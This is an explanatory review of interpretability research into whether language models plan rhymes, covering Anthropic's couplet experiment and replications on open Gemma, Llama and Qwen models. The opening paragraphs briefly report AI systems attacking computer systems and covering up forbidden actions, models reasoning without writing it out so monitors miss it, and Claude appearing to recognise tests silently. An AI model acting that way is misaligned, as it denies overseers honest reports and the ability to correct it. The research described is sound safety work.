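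Anthropic's interpretability team described its change of direction on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. That programme produced the video's experiments, and Jack Lindsey was first author of the paper containing the couplet. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work it expected to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable.

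Lindsey also gives reasons largely unrelated to the difficulty of the old goal. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Lindsey notes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. People who rely on a model's writing may therefore miss more of what it does.

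*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one of the translation tools, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description. The second tries to reconstruct the original activity from this description alone, and training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be less accurate.

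The researchers tried this on three models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the video. During safety checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Anyone can read these descriptions, whereas an attribution graph takes an expert hours to understand. But a description covers only what is present in the model at one moment and, unlike the graph for "rabbit", doesn't trace how that leads to the next word. Training also doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true, so the researchers used other methods to check their findings. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, although Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

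## Independent tests of the rhyme finding, 2025 to 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the couplet experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because it requires reading and changing the model's internal activity, and Anthropic gives the public access only to the text Claude writes. The company has also kept its transcoder private. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that building a transcoder is expensive, since training one for even a modest model takes days on a top-end graphics processor. Jacopin (2026) adds in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Anthropic didn't report how strongly it pushed the features in the couplet, so anyone copying the experiment has to guess the strength.

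Outsiders have therefore tested open models, whose weights anyone can download. The main families are Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. A label such as 9B gives a model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers learned during training.

Two months after the video, Anthropic made this work easier by releasing a free software library that draws attribution graphs for several open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 29 May 2025). Users can also change a feature's activity and see how the output changes, and the website Neuronpedia lets them explore the graphs without writing code. For Gemma, the library uses transcoders from an existing project, so users can skip training them, the most demanding step. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, both in Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote the library, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors.

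### What would count as planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both causes it to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words in between (backward planning). In their example, a model completing a sentence about the capital of Texas might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and later write "Austin" because of this. That would be forward planning only, since the model doesn't need to know the answer to write the "is" that comes first.

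The word "causes" matters because much earlier research relied on probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict something, such as a later word, from a model's internal activity. If a probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could easily predict the later output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though such counting requires no planning.

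Hanna and Ameisen also demonstrated the problem by asking models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal. They trained probes to predict the animal from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced the activity at that point with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, a technique called activation patching. If the models had relied on what the probes detected, they should have switched to that animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they patched.

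### The first tests on open models

In August 2025, Nainani, Watts and colleagues published the most direct comparison, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a word that the model would write later. Suppressing the feature also had to remove that later word from the text, and change the next word and at least one other word before the later word.

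No feature passed this test at any point in the line. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when the word was due. Some responded to sounds, and others to the idea of compulsion, as in "had to grab". So Gemma seems to have combined sound and meaning at the end of the line, as Anthropic's researchers had expected Claude to do.

This result comes from only one couplet, and the same model did plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 tasks that it solved correctly, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and reached no conclusion about the other 36. In one task, the model had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote the name of the list it was about to sort, and when the feature was suppressed, the model wrote a different program, which failed. A model can evidently plan in one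 setting and improvise in another, so a negative result on a poem is weak evidence about its abilities in general.

In January 2026, Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Two of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma. They used steering, a much simpler method than Anthropic's. For example, to turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged the model's activity at the end of lines with each rhyme, then added the difference between the two averages at a single token. They did this for 20 pairs of rhyme sounds, using 1,050 opening lines.

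Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, though less well in those worst at rhyming. This alone is weak evidence of planning, because any model that rhymes has to use the sound of that word. Changing the word's representation is a bit like giving the model a different word to rhyme with.

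Maar and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill the gap. All of them supplied the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have led towards it. Lines written under steering led towards the new rhyme about as well, even though the topic of the first line hadn't changed. This is good evidence of some backward planning.

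Steering at the newline, where Anthropic had located Claude's plan, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. It didn't work in Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers found a matching difference in the models' features. Gemma 2 9B has a feature for words that rhyme with "night" that is also active at the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second line, when there is nothing left to rhyme. The corresponding Llama feature responds to the words but not to the newline.

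Even the two Gemma models differ from Claude in that they seem to prepare a sound more readily than a particular word such as "rabbit". When Maar and colleagues tried to steer them between the rhyming words "light" and "night", the probability shifted by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B.

### Whether the rhyme shapes the line

Hanna and Ameisen's study, published in April 2026, is the closest to Anthropic's in method, because it also uses transcoders and attribution graphs. It is only partly independent, since Ameisen works at Anthropic and helped write both of the original papers, and Hanna did the research in the company's fellowship programme. Their results limit the original finding more than they extend it, so bias in Anthropic's favour is not an obvious worry, but Hanna and Ameisen could have overlooked the same problems as the earlier researchers.

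The researchers began with a simpler task than poetry, asking Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is planning to write "accountant" should choose "an" over "a". Only the 14B model did so reliably, and switching off its features for the planned words made "an" less likely. This confirms, in a different model, the small-scale planning Chris Olah had described with his "astronomer" example.

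The couplets gave a more mixed result. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time on a set of 985 opening lines. The graphs usually showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. However, when Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

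To look for backward planning, they took the second lines written with and without steering and removed the last word of each. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and had it finish both versions. It was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the words written without steering as after those written with it. In a small minority of couplets, however, the 14B model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", active before it wrote "in the night".

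This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who reported backward planning in Qwen3 models too. The results may differ because the tests did. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so the model had only the words of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, and because steering promotes the rhyme directly, it could hide a modest contribution from the words. Both teams found weaker signs of planning in smaller models.

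### Looking for the plan at the line break

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) examined where rhyme information is located in a model and whether the model uses it there. The study tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70B parameters. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the newline, and did so better in larger models. Probe results alone don't show whether a model uses this information, so they can't establish that planning at the newline is common in large models.

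They then used patching. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", and copied the activity at one token from one run into the other. With five such pairs and 20 samples for each, patching the newline in Gemma-3-27B redirected the rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the effect was near zero. The pattern was the same when Ma and Rui replaced the activity at all layers at once:

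| Model | Rhyme redirected by patching the last word | Rhyme redirected by patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Most of these models rhyme by using the last word directly, even though the newline also contains usable information about the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this information moves from the last word to the newline about halfway through the model's layers. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens. Patching only the route through those five heads redirected 57% of rhymes.

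Five pairs is a small sample, and results for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90%. But the steering experiments, which used far more data, produced the same contrast between the three largest models. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, so their finding doesn't conflict with the newline effect that Maar and colleagues saw in Gemma 2 9B.

Jacopin's study of September 2026 tests four models at the small end of the scale, from 0.6B to 2.6B parameters, on a single consumer graphics card. It partly corrects Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), which presented its results as a replication of Anthropic's. In the earlier paper, Jacopin intervened at the token just before the rhyme. An intervention there can change the next word directly, so its effect is compatible with the model improvising the rhyme rather than planning it.

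In the new study, Jacopin injected a word at the newline and let the model write the whole next line. Across 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word 703 times but had no such effect on the rhyme. A typical line, "Around the town, she went about", still rhymes with the original poem. In Anthropic's wider test on Claude, by contrast, the injected word ended the line in 70% of poems.

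A feature-based experiment can fail because the researcher chose the wrong features, so Jacopin also patched the newline directly. He used pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third. When he replaced all the activity at the newline, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with activity from the other poem, the model produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. The model doesn't rhyme reliably, but it produced the original rhyme in 357 of the unpatched lines, so patching could have had a much larger effect.

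Jacopin calls his results a "boundary condition rather than a refutation". The models he studied are probably far smaller than Claude, and his results don't show that Anthropic was wrong about Haiku.

### Why the results differ

Model size is probably part of the explanation. Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improved with size, with forward planning developing first. Jacopin suggests that models below some size may choose their rhymes only when they need them. He also writes that Hanna and Ameisen "reproduce rhyme planning" on Qwen3, but they concluded that these models use little planning in couplets, so the case for size is weaker than his description suggests.

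Model size can't explain where the rhyme information is located, though. Gemma 2 9B has a newline effect, but the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Neither does Gemma-3 12B, which is also larger than Gemma 2 9B and comes from the same developer.

Model family looks more important, since both open models with a clear newline effect are Gemmas. Gemma's tokenizer splits a comma and the line break after it into two tokens, while Qwen's and Llama's combine them. This difference can't fully explain the effect, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate the two and show no effect at the newline. Ma and Rui leave open whether something in the design or training of Gemma-3-27B sets it apart.

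Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, generally did better than base models on their planning measures. But both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the two Gemma models showed the newline effect, so instruction tuning didn't create it. Nainani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about code. Their base model solved all 11 of the tasks that the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 that the tuned model had planned. The base model still planned in many of those cases, sometimes towards the wrong word.

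Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan backwards. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might create more pressure to plan. This is plausible, but none of the five studies tested it.

The way researchers find features could also produce false negatives. Anthropic started from Claude's choice of "rabbit" and traced the influences backwards. Jacopin had no software for drawing graphs of these influences with his transcoders, so he searched for features that directly promote rhyming words. That search is more likely to find features that act just before a word appears, and could miss a more abstract plan. His patching experiment and Ma and Rui's are more convincing on this point because they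 copy all the activity at a token, whatever features it contains.

The choice of rhyme as a test case may also matter. In his earlier paper, Jacopin looked for comparable groups of features in code and cooking and found none. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* attributes the rhyme features to the large amount of poetry and nursery rhymes on the web. The direct evidence for this is thin, since putting web formatting around the rhyming words raised the rhyme rate only from 78 to 81%. But the paper reasonably argues that a model could plan in other areas without having features that make the plan easy to see.

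The studies suggest that a model can write a rhyme in at least two ways: it can copy the sound to the line break, or leave it at the last word and retrieve it when needed. Knowing which one a model uses does not show how much the rhyme shapes the rest of the line. The evidence on that question is weaker for open models than Anthropic's evidence from its one couplet.

### Reasoning circuits and a newer Claude

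The two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin may be more common across models than planning a rhyme at the newline. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had already used the open tools to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the Gemma circuits "look similar to those in Claude", a far larger model. If so, Gemma-2-2B shares this mechanism with Claude even though it improvised the carrot couplet. However, the comparison comes from people involved in the original work, and they don't quantify the similarity.

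Anthropic itself has repeated the couplet test on a newer model. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions, to Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activity at the newline mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, then converted the change back into activity and added it at the newline. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

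The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their edit did not give Claude a fully coherent alternative plan. They suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or matter most at a layer they did not steer.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, says simply that Opus 4.6 "plans to end its rhyme" with "rabbit". It also warns that the descriptions can be wrong. One description for this couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic had also published the couplet more than a year earlier, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training and could have been remembering the "rabbit" rhyme, though that would not explain the lines about mice.
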